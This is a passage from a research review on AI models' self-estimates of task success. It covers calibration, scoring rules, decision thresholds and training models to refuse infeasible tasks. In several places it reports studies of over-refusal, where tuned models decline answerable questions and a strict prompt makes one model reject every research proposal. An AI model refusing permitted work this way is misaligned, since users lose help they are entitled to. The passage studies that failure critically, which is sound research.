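|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

The prompt lowered all of GPT's estimates about equally and didn't improve their ranking. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for faulty patches than for correct ones, as we would expect if it really helped them tell the two apart. But neither difference is significant, so a larger experiment would have to confirm the effect.

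A developer can get a uniform shift more cheaply with Platt scaling, which converts each estimate s into a new probability q:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).

The developer chooses a and b to fit tasks whose outcomes are already known. As long as a is positive, the adjustment keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. With a = 1 and b = −1.35, for example, estimates of 50%, 73% and 90% become about 30%, 35% and 39%.

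Applying Platt scaling, a simple formula, to GPT's ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from the bug-finding prompt. The ECE on new tasks may be somewhat higher, since Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the formula on separate tasks. Platt scaling also needs past outcomes, but the bug-finding prompt does not require them.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares several ways of predicting whether small coding agents will succeed. The method with the lowest ECE was not always the best at ranking successes above failures. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, calibrated estimates based on output-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520. A classifier that used the model's internal activations, followed by Platt scaling, had a worse ECE of 0.040 but a better AUROC of 0.784.

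The bug-finding prompt also made the three models agree less often. Before the work, they gave the same verdict on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared verdicts were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared verdicts were right. Kaddour and colleagues see this as productive disagreement. But most attempts fail, so lowering every estimate would also make more verdicts correct, even without better judgement.

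### Falling confidence during the run

Confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the drop would give a user little help in deciding which runs to stop early.

Claude's confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), a weak but statistically significant relationship. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the other two. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.51 to 0.53, so its estimates became more realistic on average but no better at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

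Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it completed only 22 tasks, and the size of its drop in confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

Estimates rose again once the estimating agent saw a finished patch. Claude's average went from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61%. Much of the earlier doubt may therefore have arisen because the work still looked incomplete. A user who stopped every Claude run in which confidence fell would have stopped nearly all of them.

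### Why another study found rising confidence

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked through coding tasks. The two studies collected estimates in quite different ways.

In the earlier experiment, the model doing the task estimated its own chances, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent to review the record. A model that has just chosen an approach may rate its chances of success higher than a reviewer that did not choose it.

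The timing also differed. When a Sonnet model finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps. The later averages therefore include many estimates about completed solutions, while the reviewers' last checkpoint came three-quarters of the way through the run.

The prompts may also have pushed the estimates in opposite directions. The Sonnet models were told that their 70 tool calls were more than the task strictly needed, and were asked how likely they were to resolve the issue with the remaining calls. The reviewers were asked about signs of confusion, which encourages them to look for problems. They also judged a different Claude model on harder tasks.

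These differences could explain the conflict, but neither study varied them one at a time. *Last Step Matters* includes a partial test with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on web research questions. The researchers obtained confidence estimates from the working model in two ways, and from a separate model call that reviewed the record so far. All three estimates ranked the attempts poorly until near the end. But the comparison used AUROC, which measures only ranking, so it doesn't establish whether a separate reviewer would lower the average estimate.

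In both coding studies, Claude models were worse at telling successes from failures late in the work than at the start, as measured by AUROC, whether their average confidence had risen or fallen. The direction of that change in confidence seems to depend on how researchers ask, and in neither study was it a good reason to continue or abandon a run.

Mid-task estimates can be more useful in command-line work than in web research. *Last Step Matters* found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through command-line tasks, compared with an average of at most 0.60 halfway through web research. The researchers think this is because a research agent can drop one line of search for another without lasting consequences, so its confidence in the current line is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be right. A coding agent's early commands change files and limit what it can do later. Agents explicitly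 changed direction in 87% of runs on one research benchmark, compared with 50% of the command-line runs. The results from SWE-bench Pro suggest that mid-task estimates aren't this useful in all coding work.

Partway through a task, looking for a specific sign of trouble may work better than asking for a general estimate. In a small test on web research, the same researchers had GLM-5.1 look for repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's runs. Halfway through, this predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for repeated failed searches.

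### Ratings of effort

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, from chess problems to translation, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and effort spent. The researchers treated a high effort rating as a prediction of failure.

Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model had an AUROC 6.7 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 8.9 points higher for open ones. These gains are probably a little inflated, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. But adding effort to confidence improved predictions more than adding any other rating, and effort kept some predictive value after they controlled for answer length and an outside rating of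 difficulty.

Effort ratings did best on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings more often did best on factual recall, where a model can produce a wrong fact as easily as a right one. The paper also reports that effort is less optimistic than confidence, but this is harder to interpret because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 isn't a probability of success.

Most of these ratings came after the answer, so they couldn't help a user decide whether to give the model the task. In another experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues told models to reflect on a rating before deciding whether to answer a hard question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28.2% of the questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of those it answered after reflecting on confidence, and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Declining questions at random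 would have left its accuracy at about 28%, so it tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong.

Not every model benefited. GPT-5.2 mini did about equally well with either kind of reflection, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with reflection on effort than with reflection on confidence.

The researchers' main measure of these decisions, the F1 score for declining, also rose for Claude, from 0.49 after reflecting on confidence to 0.59 after reflecting on effort. But declining more often raises this score when most of a model's answers would be wrong, and Claude would have scored 0.84 by declining everything. If both measures cover the same pool of questions, they imply that Claude declined about 26% of the questions after reflecting on confidence and 33% after reflecting on effort, and would have failed more than 90% of the declined questions in each case. Reflecting on effort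 thus seems to have made Claude more cautious without making it noticeably worse at choosing what to decline.

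## How training data and loss functions shift the estimate

A developer who wants a more cautious model can train it on tasks labelled feasible or infeasible. The result depends on how many tasks of each kind are in the data, how many successful attempts a task needs to count as feasible, and which loss function scores the model's answers. Statisticians worked out the effects of such choices long before language models existed. Most of these choices make a model more optimistic or more cautious without changing how it ranks tasks by feasibility.

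### The mix of feasible and infeasible examples

Suppose 70% of the tasks users give a model are feasible for it, but the developer trains it on equal numbers of feasible and infeasible tasks. Developers usually train with log loss, which is lowest when the model's estimate matches the true share of feasible tasks among tasks it cannot tell apart. But the model learns that share from the training data, where infeasible tasks are more common than in real use.

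A developer can turn a 70/30 mix of feasible and infeasible tasks into an even one by keeping every infeasible task and three in seven of the feasible ones. In a group of 100 similar tasks from real use, of which 80 are feasible, this leaves about 34 feasible tasks and 20 infeasible ones, so the model learns to state a probability of 34/54, or 0.63, instead of 0.80. In a group where 60 of 100 tasks are feasible, about 26 feasible tasks remain beside 40 infeasible ones, and the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.39. If the model attempts only tasks it rates above 50%, it declines every group in which the real share of feasible tasks is below 70%, including this second group, even though it could do most of the tasks in that group.

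Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula that reverses such a shift. For an estimate s learned from an even mix and used where 70% of tasks are feasible, it is

corrected estimate = 1.4s / (1.4s + 0.6(1 − s)),

where 1.4 is 0.7/0.5 and 0.6 is 0.3/0.5. It turns 0.63 back into 0.80 and 0.39 back into 0.60. A higher s always gives a higher corrected estimate, so neither the shift nor the correction changes the order of the tasks or the AUROC.

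The researchers tested the correction on a small neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes. When only 10% of the test cases belonged to the first class, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When 70% belonged to the first class, it raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.2%, because few cases lay close enough to the threshold for the shift to change the decision.

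A developer may not know what share of users' tasks is feasible. Saerens and colleagues estimate such a share from unlabelled cases. They start with the share in the training data, correct every estimate, take the average of the corrected estimates as the new share, and repeat until the share stops changing. When the true share was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, which was close enough to raise accuracy to 93.6%.

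Weights on the training examples have the same effect as changing their number. If the developer keeps the real 70/30 mix but counts each infeasible example w times in the log loss, the best estimate for a group with a true share p is

s = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

With w = 7/3, a true 0.80 again becomes 0.63 and a true 0.60 becomes 0.39.

A developer can also use this shift deliberately. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives how many negative examples a training set needs for a classifier with a 50% threshold to act as if its threshold were higher. To make a model attempt only tasks with a true chance above 75%, the developer would multiply the number of infeasible examples by three (0.75/0.25). But Elkan recommends training on the unaltered data and then choosing a threshold for the resulting probabilities, partly because changing the mix of examples had little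 useful effect on the learning methods he examined. This also lets the developer change the threshold later without retraining the model.

### Why a fine-tuned model may not follow the formula

These calculations assume that the feasible tasks in training resemble those in real use, that the infeasible ones do too, and that only the proportions differ. This assumption fails if a developer adds infeasible examples by deleting files from ordinary requests, but most of users' infeasible tasks include the necessary files and are simply too hard. The model may then learn to look for missing files and stay optimistic about hard tasks, whatever the proportion of infeasible examples in training.

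The calculations also assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss. A language model begins fine-tuning with tendencies from earlier training, and a short run may not remove them. A model that initially gives a group of tasks a 95% chance of success may still give them 80% when training ends, even if the training data would justify 63%. If the developer instead trains for many passes over a small dataset, the model can memorize the labels, which pushes its estimates towards 0% or 100%. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the shift better than its size.

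If the training examples end in "yes" or "no", log loss adjusts the probability of producing each word. A model that always outputs the more likely word will output "yes" whether that word's probability is 0.63 or 0.99, so the user may not see even a large shift in probability unless it crosses 0.5 and changes the answer.

### How many successes make a task feasible

To label a task, researchers usually let the model attempt it several times and then apply a rule to the results. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, for example, allows a rule that requires any correct attempt or one that requires a majority. The choice matters most for tasks that the model completes only some of the time. If a task has a success rate of 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance of at least three successes is

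10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16.

The table gives the chance that a task receives the label "feasible" under four rules.

| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | Any of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 1% | under 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 16% | under 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | more than 99% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | more than 99% | 99% | 59% |

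A model trained with log loss on the "any of five" labels would learn to give an 83% chance to tasks that it completes 30% of the time. That estimate is sound if the user will run the task five times and can easily recognize a working result. If the user runs it once, the estimate is far too optimistic. The majority rule understates the chances of these tasks, but it overstates the chances of tasks that the model completes more than half of the time.

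Changing the label rule, unlike changing the mix, can alter which tasks the model ranks higher, because a model can't always tell similar tasks apart. Suppose it completes each spreadsheet task in 30% of attempts. It always completes 40% of the database tasks and never completes the rest, but it can't tell which are which. A single attempt is then more likely to succeed on a database task (40%) than on a spreadsheet task (30%). Under the "any of five" rule, however, 83% of the spreadsheet tasks are labelled "feasible", compared with 40% of the database tasks, so a model trained on those labels would rank the spreadsheet tasks higher.

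Labels from single attempts avoid this problem. They are noisy for any one task, but the noise averages out over many similar tasks, and the model learns the success rate. Kadavath and colleagues used this kind of training data. They sampled 30 answers to each question and included one copy of the question for each answer.

### Losses that reward the true probability

A model can learn to state a probability of 0.7 from training labels that are only 1 or 0 if the loss is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if stating any probability other than the one you believe gives a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy described the general form of these scores in 1956, and researchers developed them in the 1970s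 for judging forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, let p be the true chance of success and s the stated one. The expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on s, and the first is zero only when s = p. The expected log loss is

−p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

Its slope with respect to s is (s − p) / (s(1 − s)), which is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above it, so the loss is lowest when s equals p.

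Absolute error, the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, looks just as reasonable. But its expected value is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + s(1 − 2p),

which is a straight line in s. If p is above 0.5, the line slopes down and the best answer is 1. If p is below 0.5, the best answer is 0. The table gives the expected losses for a task with a true chance of 70%.

| Stated chance | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
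|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A model trained on absolute error could still make good decisions when the right threshold is 50%. It would be of little use at other thresholds, because it would give the same answer for a 55% chance and a 95% chance.

Gneiting and Raftery also recommend strictly proper scores as losses for fitting statistical models, because with enough data the fitted values approach the true ones. This holds for both the Brier score and log loss, but the two can behave very differently in a short training run. A language model computes the probability of "yes" from internal scores for the possible words. If it gives a 99% chance to a task that it fails, the slope of log loss with respect to the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores is 0.99. The slope of the Brier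 score is 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. The Brier score therefore corrects a very overconfident model only weakly, although the true probability gives the best expected score under both losses. Later experiments compare these kinds of rewards for agents.

### When an attempt is worth making

Once a model states a probability, someone has to decide how high it must be. Suppose that a successful attempt gains g, a failed one costs c, and declining gains and costs nothing. An attempt is worth making if

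pg − (1 − p)c > 0, which means p > c / (g + c).

In the contract game, where a success earned a dollar and a failure lost one, the threshold was 50%. If a working function for merging customer lists saves an hour and a broken one wastes 20 minutes, the threshold is 20/80, or 25%. If the fault goes unnoticed and takes five hours to fix, the threshold rises to 300/360, or 83%.

The 83% threshold applies to true probabilities. If 70% of real tasks are feasible but a developer trains the model on an even mix of feasible and infeasible tasks, the model will underestimate its chances. Applying the 83% threshold to those low estimates will make it decline every task with a true chance of success below about 92%.

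Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. His example is a well-known set of costs for bank loans, which assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. A developer who rewards a success with 1 and penalizes a failure by 1 could make the same mistake by also penalizing false abstention by 1, on the grounds that the user has missed a success. The reward for success already accounts for that loss, and counting it twice lowers the threshold for attempting a task from a one-half to a one-third chance of success. The extra penalty makes sense only if the refusal does further harm, for example by driving the user away.

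### Moving along the curve and raising it

Suppose a model sorts 100 feasible and 100 infeasible tasks into three groups. It rates 60 of the feasible tasks high, 30 medium and 10 low. Of the infeasible tasks, it rates 20 high, 30 medium and 50 low.

| Tasks the model attempts | Feasible recall | Infeasible recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% |
| High and medium | 90% | 50% |
| High only | 60% | 80% |
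| None | 0% | 100% |

A stricter threshold raises infeasible recall and lowers feasible recall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of feasible tasks the model accepts against the share of infeasible tasks it accepts. The area under the curve (AUROC) in this example is 0.76, wherever the developer sets the threshold.

Changing the mix, the weights or the costs should only select a different point on this curve. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) tested this on one real problem. Changing the number of examples, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs all gave classifiers on the same ROC curve.

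To raise the curve, the model has to separate tasks it previously rated alike. Suppose it learns to check whether the files named in a request exist, and this moves 15 of the infeasible tasks from medium to low. If it attempts the high and medium groups, infeasible recall rises from 50% to 65% while feasible recall stays at 90%. Training examples that teach such a cue can raise the curve, and so can less noisy labels or a chance to inspect the files before answering. Adding infeasible examples can also help if they contain cues the model hasn't yet learned.

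### Training mixes in a decision to speak

Three 2026 studies test parts of this theory on language models, though none directly measures how feasible a model judges a task to be. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a model followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right at only about 13% of the points in the dataset.

The researchers had Qwen3-8B reason before each decision and kept only the cases it decided correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on those cases with three different shares of "speak" examples, computing the loss only on the final decision.

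| Training data | Macro F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.536 | 0.637 |
| 13% "speak" | 0.455 | not measured |
| 38% "speak" | 0.372 | not measured |
| 50% "speak" | 0.357 | 0.66 |

Macro F1 fell as "speak" became more common in training than in the test, while AUROC stayed about the same. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training moved the threshold but didn't weaken the model's ability to tell the two kinds of moment apart. This fits the theory, but a changed mix can't explain the whole loss, because macro F1 also fell from 0.536 to 0.455 when the mix matched the test. The evidence that this ability held steady is also weak, because it comes from two measurements, and the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 0.58 to 0.74.

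Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct decisions gave a similar result. The share of moments at which the model wrongly stayed silent fell from 58% to 40%, and the share at which it wrongly spoke rose from 23% to 33%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.637 to 0.640.

In a further run, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a correct decision, 0 for speaking wrongly and −0.5 for wrongly staying silent. Under these rewards, a model with accurate probabilities should speak whenever the chance that speaking is right exceeds 40%, slightly below the usual 50%. But the trained model spoke at 79% of the moments that called for silence. This was a single run, and part of the excess could come from a training mix with many more "speak" moments than the test. Even so, the effect of a modest change in rewards evidently isn't always small.

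The researchers did get a much better decision-maker by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to decide immediately, without reasoning, on data that still included the cases it got wrong. This version wrongly spoke at 28% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, not far from the original model's 23% with reasoning, but it missed only 8% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 58%. Treated as a yes-or-no classifier, it has an AUROC of 0.82. The fine-tuning that kept the model's reasoning used only decisions the model already got right, which could hardly teach it to recognize the others. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the original model spoke almost every time when it had to decide without reasoning. It may already have ranked the moments well but set its threshold for speaking too low.

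### Prompts that turn approval into rejection

A prompt can move a threshold without any training. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether the experiments planned in 1,099 research proposals were sound. They reconstructed the proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving out the results, and took the correct answers from the conference reviewers' scores for the full papers.

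With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals but rejected only 26.0% of the weak ones. When a stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they rejected 80.1% of the weak proposals but approved only 36.2% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates hardly changed, from 58.9% to 58.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Macro F1 fell from 54.9% to 51.1%.

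The same instruction affected the models very differently. GPT-5.4 went from approving 75% of the sound proposals to rejecting all 1,099. Claude Opus 4.6, which had approved nearly everything, ended up with 72% recall on weak proposals and 66% on sound ones, and its macro F1 rose from 60.2% to 69.1%. Moving from an extreme point on the ROC curve towards the middle can raise macro F1 by itself, so this gain doesn't show that Claude became better at telling sound proposals from weak ones.

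Because the reviewers had seen the results, Ho and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Against these judgements, the stricter prompt raised average macro F1 from about 49% to 57% instead of lowering it, but the average of the two recalls fell from 63% to 59%. The two measures probably conflict because rejecting more proposals raises macro F1 when most of them deserve rejection. Judging by the macro F1 of models that rejected everything, the experts considered about 74% of these proposals unsound, compared with 42% in the full set.

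The models could detect severe flaws. When the researchers replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with others that didn't fit each proposal's hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate under the standard prompt fell from 77% to 1%. But detecting such blatant flaws is little evidence that the models can judge ordinary weak proposals well.

### Chat training moves model families in different directions

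Developers turn a base model, which merely continues text, into a chat model by training it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This changes the data, the loss and the rewards all at once, so the theory doesn't predict which way the estimates will move. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared base and chat versions of 11 models on 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether a person will pass an exam. They asked for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure, and calculated

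skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure).

Chat training lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. The researchers suggest that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they didn't test this. The two largest Llama base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, so their skew before chat training is less certain.

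Cho and Koshiyama's skew measures how far a model's estimates of success and failure add up to more than 100%, although they call a positive skew optimism. Suppose the true chance of success is 60%. If a model's estimates are 80% for success and 20% for failure, it is too optimistic, yet its skew is zero. If they are 60% and 50%, its skew is +10, although its only error is to overestimate failure. The researchers note that GPT-5.4-mini's positive skew comes from high estimates of both outcomes. So the experiment is good evidence that chat training can push stated probabilities in opposite directions, but weak evidence about which models are optimistic.

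In the same study, warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points. In *SoundnessBench*, the same model rejected every research proposal when told to reject by default. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but telling a model what to do when in doubt may well affect its decisions far more than warning it about its bias affects its probability estimates.

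## Adding refusals to instruction-tuning data

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on thousands of requests paired with good answers, may make models optimistic about what they can do. In *Recognizing Limits*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2025) argue that if every request in the data gets an answer, the model learns always to answer because it never sees a reply like "I can't do this". The idea comes from work on factual questions, where Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had argued in *R-Tuning* that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess when it doesn't know. Both groups tried adding refusals or expressions of doubt to the training data.

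### Four kinds of infeasible task

Zhang, Xu and Cai considered models that read and write text and have no other tools. Their Infeasible Benchmark contains four kinds of task that such a model can't do:

| Kind | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | "Change my car tire on the side of the road" | 430 |
| Virtual interaction | "Which nearby stores should I go to get a hammer" | 531 |
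| Non-text input or output | "Translate spoken language in a video into another language" | 464 |
| Self-awareness | "Sketch a scenario that challenged your worldview" | 473 |

The researchers wrote a few examples of each kind, then gave GPT-4 the examples with a definition and asked for hundreds more. GPT-4 also wrote feasible tasks for comparison. Software removed near-duplicates, and two people independently checked each task. The feasible tasks tended to be longer, and a model could have used length to tell the two groups apart, so the researchers matched their lengths. This left 1,850 feasible and 1,898 infeasible tasks.

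Changing a tyre is possible for a person but out of reach for every text-only model. A model can therefore recognize that it can't do the task without assessing its own ability at coding or mathematics.

### Sorting tasks with the definitions in the prompt

The researchers told four models that a language model isn't a person, can handle only text and has no access to outside resources. They then asked each model for the probability that it could fulfil each request. The AUROC was 0.965 for GPT-4, 0.927 for Llama 2 70B Chat, 0.913 for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.858 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.056. (The GPT and PaLM versions date from early 2024.) Physical tasks were the easiest to recognize. GPT-3.5 had the most trouble with virtual interaction and self-awareness, with an AUROC of 0.791 for each.

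These scores are high partly because the prompt gave the models the rule behind the labels. GPT-4 had also written the tasks, and its AUROC fell to 0.847 on 400 new ones written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang, Xu and Cai suspect that GPT-4 spots its own infeasible tasks more easily, though Claude may also have written more borderline ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Defining Boundaries* (2024), they used tasks written by GPT-3.5 for this check, and the AUROC was 0.941.

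Longer requests were also harder to judge. In a second test set, each request combined several jobs, and the infeasible requests mixed jobs a model can do with jobs it can't. One request was for a literature review, slides for a conference, and recorded video lectures, which a model can't make. GPT-4's AUROC on these requests was 0.865, and Llama 2's was 0.672.

Without the definitions, models mostly attempted the infeasible tasks. GPT-4o refused 19.0% of those in the benchmark and 58.5% of 200 from another source. GPT-4o and GPT-4 are different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, describe a similar gap in reasoning models, which could recognize the flaws in unanswerable questions but failed to abstain. They improved abstention by monitoring a model and intervening while it answered.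 So models may attempt tasks they can't complete partly because they don't act on what they can already recognize.

A low refusal rate isn't always a fault. A model that can't look up nearby shops can still tell the user that a hardware store will sell hammers. The researchers counted refusals by searching for words of apology or denial, so they could have counted a useful reply like this as a failure to refuse.

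### Two ways to build the training data

Zhang, Xu and Cai started from 12,784 requests in Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with answers. Their selection method changes some of these answers:

1. GPT-4 estimates five times whether a language model could fulfil each request, using the prompt with the definitions.
2. If the average estimate is below 0.5, the request counts as infeasible. This applied to about 7.5% of the data, or roughly 960 requests.
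3. A refusal replaces the original answer to each of these requests. The researchers drew it at random from ten prepared sentences, such as "I can't perform that action."
4. All other answers stay as they are.

For their augmentation method, the researchers generated new infeasible requests, paired them with refusals from the same list and added them to the original data without changing it. The roughly 960 infeasible requests already in Alpaca therefore kept their original answers.

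Those 960 requests complicate the explanation for the models' optimism, because the data left out refusals and also contained hundreds of replies that attempt something a text-only model can't do.

As a control, the researchers also replaced the answers to randomly chosen requests with refusals. The share of refusals was the same under all three methods. They then fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-2-7B, two small open models from 2023, on each version of the data.

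### Which requests the tuned models refuse

The table gives the refusal rates on the benchmark's infeasible tasks, the 200 other infeasible tasks, 185 held-out Alpaca requests and more than 700 Alpagasus requests, which the researchers treat as feasible. The win rate, a measure of helpfulness, is the share of Alpaca requests for which GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's reply to LLaMA-2-7B-chat's.

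| Model and data | Benchmark (infeasible) | Other infeasible | Alpaca | Alpagasus | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, original | 6.3% | 10.5% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 35.7% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, random | 8.6% | 16.5% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 33.6% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, selection | 20.0% | 66.0% | 8.6% | 13.4% | 33.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, augmentation | 19.1% | 25.5% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 37.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, original | 18.7% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 55.1% |
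| LLaMA-2-7B, random | 29.1% | 14.0% | 18.4% | 13.3% | 29.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, selection | 32.1% | 73.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, augmentation | 30.0% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 43.2% |

Random refusals raised LLaMA-2-7B's refusal rate by about 10 points on the benchmark's infeasible tasks and by 11 points on the Alpaca requests, so the model refused more often without getting better at choosing which tasks to refuse. Selection raised refusals by 13 points on the benchmark and one point on Alpaca, while augmentation raised them by 11 points on the benchmark and not at all on Alpaca. Both methods therefore taught the model something about which tasks to decline, but it still attempted about two thirds of the benchmark's infeasible tasks.

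Zhang, Xu and Cai prefer selection because of its results on the other infeasible tasks, where LLaMA-2-7B refused 73.5% after selection and 17.5% after augmentation. They think the augmented data undoes much of the training because it still includes answers to infeasible requests. But this doesn't explain why the two methods did about equally well on the benchmark. Augmentation may have had an advantage there because its new requests were produced in much the same way as the benchmark's.

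Selection also looks worse on the larger set of feasible requests. On Alpagasus, it raised refusals from 7.3% to 13.4% for OpenLLaMA-3B and from 8.5% to 12.9% for LLaMA-2-7B. For the larger model, random refusals led to about the same increase. The Alpaca test has only 185 requests, so one percentage point is about two requests. It may also include some infeasible requests, as the training data did, so some of the refusals may have been right.

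The tuned models wrongly declined requests that superficially resemble infeasible ones. One request was for "an example of a time when an animal displayed heroism", which sounds a little like a question about the model's own experiences. Another, about whether a song can be reproduced on a synthesizer, mentions audio but needs only a text answer.

False abstention, which the researchers examined to explain the loss of helpfulness, can account for only a small part of it. After augmentation, LLaMA-2-7B refused slightly fewer Alpaca requests, yet its win rate fell by 12 points. After selection, its refusal rate rose by one point and its win rate fell by 11. Unless the keyword search missed many refusals, GPT-4o must have rated the model's other answers lower, and the study doesn't establish why.

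### Refusing questions the model could answer

For factual questions, a developer can label the data by checking the model's own answers. *R-Tuning* has the model answer every training question once, then adds "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training data if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model thus learns the correct answer in both cases, along with an expression of confidence. In a variant, an expression of doubt replaces the answer to the questions the model got wrong.

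Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported large gains in accuracy, but they counted only the questions that the tuned model attempted. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it attempts only ten and gets nine right, it scores 90% on this measure, although it declined 51 questions it could have answered correctly.

A better test in the same study ranked all answers by the model's confidence and calculated average precision, which is high if correct answers come before wrong ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, R-Tuning changed average precision by at most 3.5 points for the two smaller models. For LLaMA-13B, it raised average precision by 10 to 17 points in three of four tests. This suggests that the larger model learned to rank its answers better, although average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right.

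False abstention, which this literature calls over-refusal, can be severe. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues replaced the answers to questions a model got wrong with "I don't know" and trained the model on the result. Its accuracy fell by more than a third on both TriviaQA (trivia questions), from 45.05% to 28.57%, and Natural Questions (questions from web searches), from 24.65% to 15.93%. A large share of refusals in the training data lowers feasible recall in any case, but Zhu and colleagues identify two further causes of over-refusal.

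One problem with adding refusals to instruction-tuning data is that similar questions get opposite labels. A model may answer one question about a minor battle correctly and miss another that it can barely distinguish from the first. If most such questions are paired with refusals in the training data, the model may learn to refuse them all.

The other cause is that fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the labels still describe the old model. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions that it already answered correctly and with high certainty. The probability it gave the right choice then rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. This figure probably overstates how many labels became wrong, because a rise from 10% to 15%, for example, doesn't make a question answerable.

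Their method, CRaFT, drops wrongly answered questions if the model improves on them during such a trial run. It then keeps the questions the model answers correctly with the highest certainty and those it answers wrongly with the lowest. The researchers report less over-refusal and better overall performance. But the filter tends to exclude questions the model gets wrong with high certainty, and a refusal may help users most on those questions.

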